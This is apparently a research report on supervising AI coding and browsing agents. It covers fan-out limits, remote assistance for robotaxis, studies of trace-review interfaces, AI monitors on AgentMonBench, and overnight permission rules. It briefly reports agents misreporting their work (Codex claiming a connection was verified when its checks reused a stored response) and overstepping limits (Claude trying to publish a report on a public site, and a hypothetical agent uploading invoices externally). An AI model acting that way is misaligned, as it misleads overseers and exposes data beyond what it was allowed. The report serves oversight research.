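The laboratory studies and the incidents provide no comparison of the main ways to schedule supervision. A controlled experiment could randomly assign developers to watch an agent continuously, check it every 30 minutes, or check it only when it asks them to. Each developer would have other work to do during a four-hour session, so the experiment could measure how much supervising the agent interferes with that work.

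The experiment should also vary what people see. Everyone would see a status line, test scores and the agent's summary, and half of each group would also see the full trace and diff. Without this comparison, a poor result for frequent checks would not show whether people had stopped paying attention or the screen had contained nothing worth noticing.

The researchers would plant one error in each session at a random time and measure the catch rate, detection delay and false alarms. Some errors would be visible in the summary and others only in the trace. One error per session keeps errors rare, as they are in real work, but requires many participants. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 65% would take about 170 developers per group, or roughly 1,000 for six groups. That is about as many as Anthropic recruited for its experiment on permission prompts.

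Developers who watch continuously will spend more time on the agent, and might catch more errors for that reason alone. A fair comparison would look at errors caught per hour of attention and also count the damage to the developers' other work. If the half-hourly group caught nearly as many errors as the continuous group with far less time and disruption, employers would have good reason to set fixed times for checking. If only the groups with the full trace caught the hidden errors, a faster way to see the same summary on a phone would add little.

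## How many agents one person can supervise

A developer with one agent only has to decide how often to check it. With several, the developer also has to divide time among them, and if there are too many, an agent that needs help will wait too long for it. Fan-out is the number of agents or vehicles one person can supervise before that happens. The term comes from robotics, where researchers began working out more than twenty years ago how many robots one operator could run.

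### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with how long an operator can ignore a robot. A neglected robot makes progress for a while, then slows or stops, perhaps because it has met an obstacle or finished its last instruction. The neglect time, NT, is how long its performance stays acceptable. The operator then spends an interaction time, IT, getting it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and nobody can see exactly when an operator is thinking about a particular robot.)

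Each robot takes IT minutes of the operator's time in every NT + IT minutes, so the most robots one operator can handle is:

(NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent works well for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention. While it works, the developer can give five other agents four minutes each before the first one needs attention again. The formula gives 20/4 + 1, or six agents.

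That schedule has no slack. It only works if the agents need help one after another and the developer notices each one immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added a waiting time, WT:

NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits three minutes while the developer finishes with another and remembers what the waiting one was doing, the result falls from six agents to 20/7 + 1, or about 3.9. Cummings and Mitchell treat even the lower figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

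They also cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. The developer in the example would be busy 100% of the time with six agents and 67% of the time with four.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the same idea to work out how much other work or how many more robots an operator's free time would allow. Olsen and Goodrich describe a test in which Crandall measured free time by having people do mental arithmetic while driving a robot. With the more autonomous controls, participants did many more sums and drove slightly better, although few people took part. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead used measured fan-out to calculate how much effort each robot required.

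A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. An operator can ignore a slow robot for longer, but the robot gets no more done. A robot might also run for hours only because someone spent most of the morning writing its instructions, just as an agent might need a ten-page specification before it can work alone.

### Supervising four drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, while the person rerouted them when the situation changed and, with most of the displays, gave the orders to arm and fire. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

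The drones spent 63% of their waiting time in the easier session, and 72% in the harder one, waiting for someone to notice a problem. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in a queue while the person dealt with another drone. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time in their formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on which of four displays people used.

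The smallest drop came with a display that armed and fired automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds, which resembles auto-approve. People using it had fewer actions to take, but they still overlooked drones that needed a new plan. Another display highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the differences are uncertain.

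For coding agents, this suggests that answering notifications faster would fix the smaller part of the problem. A developer can use a phone to see the queue of agents waiting for answers, but that queue doesn't include agents that have misunderstood the task and kept working.

### Too little to do

In that experiment, people had a new problem every two to four minutes. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied quieter work, in which participants supervised simulated drones for four hours and had to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time and found it harder to concentrate as the session went on.

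MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* describes a simulation with four drones. The simulation required participants' input only 5% of the time, but most spent 11% of the time interacting with it, apparently because they wanted more to do. Some checked their phones, read a book or got up for a snack.

The best performer concentrated for most of the session. The second best was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% lower, because he kept switching his attention back to the drones. This gives some support for checking an agent at regular intervals while doing something else. The researchers observed who was distracted and didn't assign anyone to be, so the result doesn't show that distraction improves performance, as MIT News suggests it may.

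People with too many vehicles miss one problem while dealing with another, and people with too little to do miss problems because they stop looking. Adding vehicles would relieve the boredom, but the formula is a poor guide to how many one person can supervise. If four drones take up 5% of someone's time, the formula implies that the person could supervise 80. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator also has to remember what each robot is doing, so the effort per robot rises as the number grows. A person fully occupied by routine work also has no time left when several things go wrong at once.

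### Seventy assistants and three thousand cars

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote assistants to help when a vehicle is unsure what to do. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how this works. At nearly all of them, the assistants can advise the vehicle but not drive it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says that if nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

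Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 taxis, or 43 cars per assistant. But many of those cars are parked, and the 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the emergency services. Mileage gives a better estimate. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If they averaged 15 miles an hour on the road, about 1,600 were driving at any one time, or 23 per assistant. The number would be higher in the evening and lower before dawn.

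One person can support that many cars because assistants answer questions from the cars instead of watching them. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a car sends a specific question, such as whether a path around an obstacle is usable, and the system assigns it to any free assistant with the right training. Answers arrive within seconds on average. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and, in the vast majority of cases, resolves the question before the assistant responds. The assistant is then free to take another question.

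Pooling also helps with uneven demand. If each assistant had 23 cars of their own, one could be overwhelmed while another had nothing to do. Developers mostly supervise only their own agents, which is less efficient for the same reason.

Nobody outside these companies can calculate the neglect time of their cars. All seven companies refused to say how often people help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo also told Markey that its ratio of assistants to vehicles was confidential.

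Waymo's fleet has since grown to about 4,000 cars, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves. The remaining requests may be harder, though. According to Motional's reply to Markey, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If software takes over the quick requests first, interaction time could rise along with neglect time, and fan-out would grow more slowly than the falling number of requests suggests.

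### When the lights went out in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that "a concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers in already jammed streets.

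Waymo told a city hearing in March that its cars had coped early in the outage and that delays built up as it continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes these stoppages as over 1,500 stalled cars, but some cars must have stopped more than once. It also reports that a Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company's phone line for the emergency services also backed up, and that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

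The average workload over the day would not have predicted any of this. Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a request, and each request had taken an assistant half a minute, requests spread evenly over 11 hours would have kept only about five people busy. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty two months later. The requests must have arrived much closer together, taken much longer to answer, or both.

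Suppose 800 cars each send one question at the same moment. Seventy assistants who each take half a minute per question can answer 140 a minute, so the last car waits almost six minutes, assuming no car in any other city needs help. By then, the first cars may have reached another dark traffic signal and sent another question.

The fan-out formula treats each vehicle as independent, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to request help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. Assistants who see one car at a time may not know which ones to move.

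Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiments, said the episode showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

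Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and it told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. The first change probably matters more, because it prevents requests that share a cause. Another remedy is to run fewer vehicles. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer taxis available if necessary. A developer can similarly limit the workload by not starting another agent while two are waiting for answers.

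### People running several coding agents

Personal accounts from 2026, such as Denicola's and Vorwerck's, show that some developers run several agents at once. Cursor's lock-screen display can track eight agents, so the company presumably expects some customers to run that many. None of this shows how many agents a person can supervise well, because nobody counted the mistakes these developers missed, and people whose setups failed are less likely to recommend them.

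The best measurement of scale comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who found that agents at Anthropic did six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. This ratio measures how much work people delegate, not how much they supervise. If all the agent work happened during office hours, the average employee had six agents running at a time. If the agents ran around the clock while the employee worked eight hours a day, the average was two.

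The "brain fry" survey linked overseeing several agents to mental fatigue, but it doesn't identify a number of agents at which the strain begins.

Turn lengths give a rough estimate of fan-out under the formula. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's early-2026 data lasted 45 seconds. If the developer needs two minutes to read the result and reply, fan-out is 0.75/2 + 1, or about 1.4, so a second agent would spend some of its time waiting for the developer. For a rare 45-minute turn and five minutes of reading, fan-out is 10. The number of agents a person can run therefore depends heavily on the kind of task. Both figures are probably too high, because an agent can go wrong long before its turn ends.

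Olsen and Goodrich describe a more direct measurement, which is to add robots until the team gets no more done. Researchers could give developers one, three, six and ten agents on comparable tasks and measure how much correct work each developer accepts in a day. They would also need to count the errors each developer missed, because otherwise a developer who accepted work without reading it would appear to have the highest fan-out.

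### Where coding agents differ from cars

Coding agents can have the same problem as the San Francisco taxis. If a login expires or a shared testing service fails, every agent that depends on it may stop within minutes and ask for help. The developer may receive eight notifications with one cause and waste time treating them as separate problems. Agents can also get in each other's way, as the taxis did, for example by editing the same files. Olsen and Goodrich call a related limit "task saturation", where extra robots add nothing because the task has no room for them.

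A paused software agent usually only delays the work, whereas a car that stops for six minutes may be blocking an ambulance. A developer can therefore tolerate a longer queue than Waymo can, unless an agent has stopped halfway through a change to a live system.

The comparison is weakest on interaction time. A remote assistant can usually answer a question about the street in front of a car without knowing how the trip began. Even so, a federal investigation cited in Markey's report found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. But after three hours of work, a coding agent may ask which of two database designs to use, and the developer can't answer sensibly without knowing what happened in those hours.

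A coding agent's interaction time therefore grows with its neglect time, but people usually apply the formula with a fixed interaction time. Suppose each check takes two minutes, plus one minute of reading for every ten minutes the agent has worked. After 20 minutes of work, a check takes four minutes, and fan-out is six, as before. If the agent can work alone for four hours, a fixed interaction time of four minutes would allow 61 agents. But the developer now needs 26 minutes to catch up with each agent, so fan-out is about 10, and it stays below 11 however long the agents run.

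Developers can get past that limit by reading less. If they only skim a summary, each look takes four minutes again and the formula gives 61 again, but they would miss most of the errors that the summary leaves out. The formula doesn't account for the share of errors a person catches, so any claim about how many agents someone can run needs to include that share.

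## What the supervisor's screen should show

A supervisor who reads only an agent's summary can catch only the errors that are visible in it, as happened to the researchers who watched their agents' scores and not the notebook. A full trace shows more, but it can run to hundreds of steps, and few people will read them all. Researchers have therefore begun to compare ways of presenting the same work by giving people an agent's output, some of it wrong, and counting how many errors they find.

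Several of these comparisons use Magentic-UI, an open-source interface that Microsoft Research built for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in which the user edits and accepts a plan, then sees text about each action on one side of the screen and the agent's live browser on the other. When the agent completes a step, the interface collapses that step's actions under a heading. A dot beside each session shows whether the agent needs input, and screenshots of the browser remain available afterwards.

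### Errors people missed in the ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this interface, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and check as much as they liked, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result, including ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task.

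In the only failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed all three items as added, and the participant believed the trace, but the basket in the browser contained only two. Other participants noticed a problem but did not intervene. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

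Participants still liked the interface. Mozannar and colleagues, apparently describing the same 12 participants, report a usability score of 74.6 out of 100, and three quarters of participants agreed the system was easy to use. How much people like a screen is therefore a poor guide to whether they find errors when using it.

### The aquarium tickets, worked through

The family in the task has two adults and two children, aged five and two, and plans four visits. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost $300 in total. Day tickets for four visits would cost 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) = $440, so the passes would save $140.

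In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. An estimate of $20 would give a saving of $100. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three got the right answer.

Other choices affected the answer but were not mistakes. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this differently, for example by using the average price or only weekend prices. The aquarium also had separate prices for Washington State residents, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. If residents paid $30 and $20, the passes would save only $20, and the family might not bother with them. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

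The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the website's layout. Visitors to the aquarium's site have to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently left it unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed the user was a resident.

A supervisor could follow every step in a trace of the aquarium task without learning that the family might qualify for cheaper tickets. The agent opens the ticket page, reads the prices, multiplies and subtracts, and each step can look sensible.

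### Flowchart, citations or specification

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three ways to summarise finished work. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short written answer with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below them, it listed the assumptions behind the answer. For the aquarium, a requirement might be the price for a five-year-old, and an assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington.

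Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used each design to judge three answers, two of which were wrong. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart and the specification differ by only six judgments (9 of 23 against 15 of 23). Each design also had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification group may have been easier to find. People spent about a third longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, so the extra reading may explain some of its advantage.

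The participants' explanations are better evidence against the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right page without showing that it misread the price there. Participants praised the specification for listing assumptions, and one ranked it first because it showed what the agent could not find. But some found it hard to connect the separate items to what the agent had done.

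### The combined interface

The final design attached a specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and highlighted the matching part of a screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

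Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is an effect size of g = −0.65. If the times followed a bell curve, the average person with the new interface would be faster than about 74% of people with the old one. Across all answers, right and wrong, the new interface saved only 12 seconds on average (g = −0.29).

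Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), which is two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from participants accepting right answers they had rejected with the old interface, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

Confidence changed more. People who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). On the same bell-curve assumption, the average person who missed an error with the new interface was more confident than about 80% of those who missed one with the old. Higher confidence makes a missed error worse, because a supervisor who is sure of the answer has little reason to look again.

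These estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time spent finding errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so accuracy may have improved greatly or declined moderately. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

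The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even when it hadn't. This made the agent's claims more convincing. A designer could reserve the tick for requirements that something other than the agent has checked, and use a plainer mark for the agent's own claims. But in a real product, a model would probably do that checking, and it would make mistakes too.

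### Finding a fact and noticing a mistake

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that sorts an agent's trace into an activity feed, a timeline, a terminal view and a technical log. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one trace in AgentGUI and a similar number about another trace in an existing dashboard. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the existing dashboard. Part of the accuracy gap comes from one person who scored 50% with the existing dashboard, where the other seven averaged about 84%.

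The quiz questions covered matters such as which files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Participants knew from the quiz what to look for, where to look, and that the answer was there. Someone trying to catch an error has to think of the question first. Anyone asked whether the agent had used resident prices could have quickly checked the aquarium's ticket page, but ten of the 12 participants never thought of the question.

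In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this second ability. They had 36 programmers build short Python functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code broke one of the less obvious requirements but still passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

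Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they dealt with the defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Skill probably mattered too. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six and seven people in those groups. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

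In other tasks, the agent's mistake made a check fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. Programmers readily recognised these errors, but they had to, because they couldn't move on until the checks passed. The warning may have kept them alert for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If that small comparison is right, a warning on the screen helps supervisors catch the error it describes and perhaps the next one, but not later ones.

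### Choices the agent never mentioned

Software might raise the right question when a supervisor doesn't think of it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench to measure how well AI models can do this. The models, called monitors, read an agent's work and pick out the decisions a person should check. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each.

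- **SpecGAP** uses existing programs with detailed written requirements. The researchers delete several requirements, and the monitor has to find what the code does that the document no longer specifies. One deleted rule covered how a test scores unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of the models that take it.
- **SilentSwap** leaves the requirements complete but changes five behaviours in the code, in ways that the program's existing tests don't detect. For example, the program might accept answers with a similar meaning where the document calls for an exact match.
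- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions from the Stanford collection. The researchers cut each session off just before the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data. The monitor has to work out which decision the user should have been asked about.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models and scored them from 0 to 1. With the plain record, the best model on each part scored 0.49 for finding the deleted requirements, 0.69 for explaining the changed behaviours and 0.51 for naming the decision the user disputed. Long records made the job harder. In FeedbackTrace, three of the models together pointed to a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions but 42% of the longest.

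The researchers then used a program to organise the record before the monitor read it. For a session, the program groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, and links every item to the original. This helped all eight models find the relevant evidence in all three parts, but helped less with understanding it. The best scores rose only to 0.56, 0.73 and 0.52.

Sun and colleagues checked what information three of the models had when they failed. In FeedbackTrace, the relevant events were fully visible in every failure. Like the programmers, the models had the evidence but didn't identify it as important.

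Every example in these tests contained something to find, but in a further test, half contained nothing worth raising. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that needed attention and 88% of those that didn't, so its flags gave almost no information about which sessions to check. GLM-5.3 did better with the organised record, flagging 54% of the sessions that needed attention and 16% of those that didn't. At those rates, if 10 of a company's 100 sessions needed attention, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20 sessions, five of them correctly. That would help an administrator who can't read all 100, but half of the problem sessions would get no flag.

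Sun and colleagues also added their review method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex ran four checks on its connection to an outside service. All four passed, and Codex reported that it had verified the connection, but the checks had reused a stored response and Codex had sent no live request. A supervisor who saw only "4 of 4 checks passed" on a lock screen could have been misled. With the review added, Codex inspected the records and reported that the connection remained unverified. The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without, so the example doesn't show how often the method works.

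### Watching an agent on deceptive web pages

A supervisor may also need to notice that someone is misleading the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, doing eight others. While watching, they could signal approval by letting the recording play or disagreement by skipping ahead.

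People avoided more of the tricks when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for pre-selected settings and from 45% to 82% for confusingly worded questions. Tang and colleagues count 14 of the 16 designs as improved, but by their figures ten improved, two declined, and four were avoided by everyone under both conditions. In one of the declines, on pages that falsely suggested visitors had to register, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people saw each design under each condition, so one person's choice changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

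We can't tell from this comparison how much the human added to the agent. In an earlier phase, Operator worked alone, avoided 11 of the 16 tricks, and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five had the lowest avoidance rates when people supervised, between 25% and 82%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the agent, and people seem to have done worst on the decisions it would have asked them about.

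People often avoided a trick by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without working out what was wrong with the page. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Some looked only at the item the agent had picked, including one who said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones."

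The screen contributed to this. It showed the agent's text on one side and its browser on the other, much like Magentic-UI, and eight participants said they switched back and forth and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest putting the agent's reasons and highlights on the web page itself, along with what it inspected and which alternatives it considered, but they didn't test this. Microsoft's final interface used similar highlighted screenshots, and people caught no more errors with them, although that interface was for reviewing finished work rather than watching it happen.

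### What a phone can show

These experiments took place on computers, so the results apply to phones only by inference. Microsoft's final interface placed the requirement, the matching text and the screenshot on one screen. A phone would have to show them one after another, and the supervisor would have to remember each while looking at the next. Participants with a full-sized screen and little else to do caught only about half of the wrong answers, and someone on a train will probably catch fewer. But a supervisor has usually set the task and knows what the answer should look like, whereas these participants judged tasks written by others.

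Phones are well suited to questions about what the user wants. "Do you live in Washington?" fits in a notification, and the family can answer it without reading the trace. The agent could make the question more useful by adding that the passes save $140 at standard prices and $20 at resident prices. But to ask it, the agent has to recognise that it is making a choice, and the models in AgentMonBench often failed to recognise such choices in other agents' work.

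A supervisor can also pause an agent on a vague suspicion, because a mistaken pause usually only delays the task. The participants who ended tasks at the first surprise avoided many tricks that they hadn't identified.

Plans are probably in between. Users reject them far more often than they reject permission prompts, and a supervisor can tell from a phone that a plan leaves out something they asked for. It is harder to tell whether the plan will work, because that may depend on code the plan doesn't show.

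A supervisor usually needs the full evidence before accepting finished work. The supervisor has to open the aquarium's own page to confirm the child's ticket price. A programmer looking for a silent defect has to compare the code with the requirements or run a new test, and Cursor's app, for example, has no terminal to run one in. A short diff may be readable on a phone, but a supervisor who is about to merge a large change, delete data or approve a payment should be able to see the original sources, not just the agent's account of them.

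Some results, such as a chart or the layout of a web page, are easier to judge by eye, and a phone can display them well. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes laboratory work in which the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Problems the person caught led to between 8% and 18% of all corrections across three experiments. For this kind of check, a picture of the result is more useful on a small screen than another paragraph of summary.

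A phone should also make it easy to postpone a decision. In Microsoft's first study, four participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked them to accept or reject an action. A supervisor on a phone would benefit from a different third option, a button that keeps the work on hold until they reach a desk. Without one, they may approve something they can't properly check because it is probably fine and refusing it seems unjustified.

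### Which features have evidence behind them

The evidence is stronger for features that help people find things quickly than for features that help them catch more errors. The table separates features that researchers have tested with some success from those supported by mixed results, tests without people, or participants' requests.

| Feature | Status | Evidence | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed check with an explanation | Supported | Programmers readily recognised visible failures but fixed only 39% of silent defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 36 programmers |
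| A trace sorted by type of activity | Supported for looking up facts | 90 seconds per question, down from 145 (Zhao and colleagues) | 8 people |
| Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace | Suggested | Errors found sooner, but no more of them, and more confidence in wrong answers (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 people, after a trial of three designs with 12 |
| Automatic flags for unmentioned decisions | Suggested | Organised records improved the flags, but false alarms remained common (Sun and colleagues) | 8 AI models, 3 of them tested for false alarms |
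| Reasons and alternatives shown beside each action | Suggested | Participants had to guess the agent's reasons and overlooked alternatives (Tang and colleagues) | 22 people |

Microsoft's final study had only 24 judgments of wrong answers for each interface, too few to rule out a modest gain or loss in the number of errors people catch. A larger study could have half of its participants use a phone, since many supervisors now see the agent's work on one.

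## When to call a person, and what happens if nobody answers

When a supervisor puts off a decision until morning, the agent may keep working all night. The supervisor therefore has to decide beforehand which actions can go ahead, which must wait, and which justify waking someone. Researchers have tested few such arrangements with AI agents, so much of the case for them comes from existing products, other fields or reasoning alone.

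Suppose a developer asks an agent at 18:00 to rewrite the program that produces a company's invoices. By morning, the agent should have written the new version and compared its output with 40,000 old invoices in a test database. Colleagues in an overseas office share that database and start work at 01:00.

### Sorting actions by the damage they could do

Before leaving, the developer sorts the actions the agent may want to take by whether someone could undo them and whom they would affect.

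| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Rule for the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code and run tests on a separate branch | Yes, in seconds | Nobody else | Proceed |
| Choose how to round tax | Yes, with an hour of rework | Nobody until release | Proceed and record the choice |
| Delete old tables from the test database | Only from a backup | The overseas office | Wait until 01:00, then treat as refused |
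| Restart the test database during working hours | No, unsaved entries are lost | The overseas office | Call the developer, then the engineer on duty |
| Send invoices to an outside website | No | Customers | Refuse |
| Put the new program into use | Only partly | Customers | Refuse until a person has reviewed the work |

Anything the developer didn't foresee waits if it would change something outside the branch.

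Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale that combined reversibility and reach. A fully reversible action inside the agent's workspace scored 0, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. Anthropic graded the sessions afterwards, but the developer has to predict the harm.

Judging whether a command can be undone can be hard, because the same command may be reversible in one place and not in another. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, keeps earlier versions, but some cloud storage doesn't. Even git can't restore uncommitted work, so Claude Code's automated reviewer now receives the state of the repository before it judges a command that could discard such work.

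Ou also describes a study in which people confirmed an agent's work at selected points during a task. Tasks took 13.54% less time, and 81% of participants preferred this to confirming only at the end. The researchers placed the confirmations to minimise total time, including the time to diagnose a mistake and redo the work. The result supports checking before a mistake becomes time-consuming to fix, but it doesn't show that people prevented more irreversible harm.

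### Reviewing the plan before leaving

The agent presents its plan at 18:10. One step deletes "unused" tables from the test database, and another releases the new program. The developer adds the 01:00 deadline to the deletion and removes the release step. Both changes take a minute, and the developer can see how the steps relate, which a permission prompt at midnight wouldn't show.

Plan review has limits. The agent will discover the rounding question only when it compares invoices, and the developer reviews the plan at the end of the day, when they want to go home. Users often reject plans, but nobody has counted how many dangerous steps they notice. Ou cites a 2025 study in which existing automated safeguards were less than 60% accurate at identifying risks in plans, so a model may not be a good substitute for a human reviewer, although models have improved since. Ou recommends that a person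 approve the plan in outline and that an automated check halt the agent if it departs from the plan.

### What happens during the night

At 22:40, the agent finds that the old program rounded tax on each line of some invoices and on the total of others. It chooses to round each line, records the choice, and keeps it in a single setting so it is easy to change.

At 23:30, the agent asks to delete the old tables. The developer is asleep and doesn't see the notification. The request expires at 01:00, so the agent keeps the tables and continues the comparison.

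At 01:40, the agent can't check the layout of its invoices, so it tries to upload some to a website that offers to check them. The automated reviewer blocks the upload without calling anyone. Anthropic reports a similar internal case, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do. Anthropic now treats sending code or secrets outside as a "hard deny", which the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. A user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

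At 02:15, the comparison stalls and locks the test database, so the overseas office can't work. The agent tries to cancel the comparison and fails. Restarting the database would free it but destroy any unsaved entries. This is worth a call because waiting does harm and restarting might too.

### Refusing, pausing or continuing

Refusing a request that nobody answers prevents any damage the action might have caused and lets the agent work on something else. Codex users can switch off whole categories of request. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, Codex then automatically refuses those requests instead of approving them. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex often found another acceptable route after the automated reviewer denied a request.

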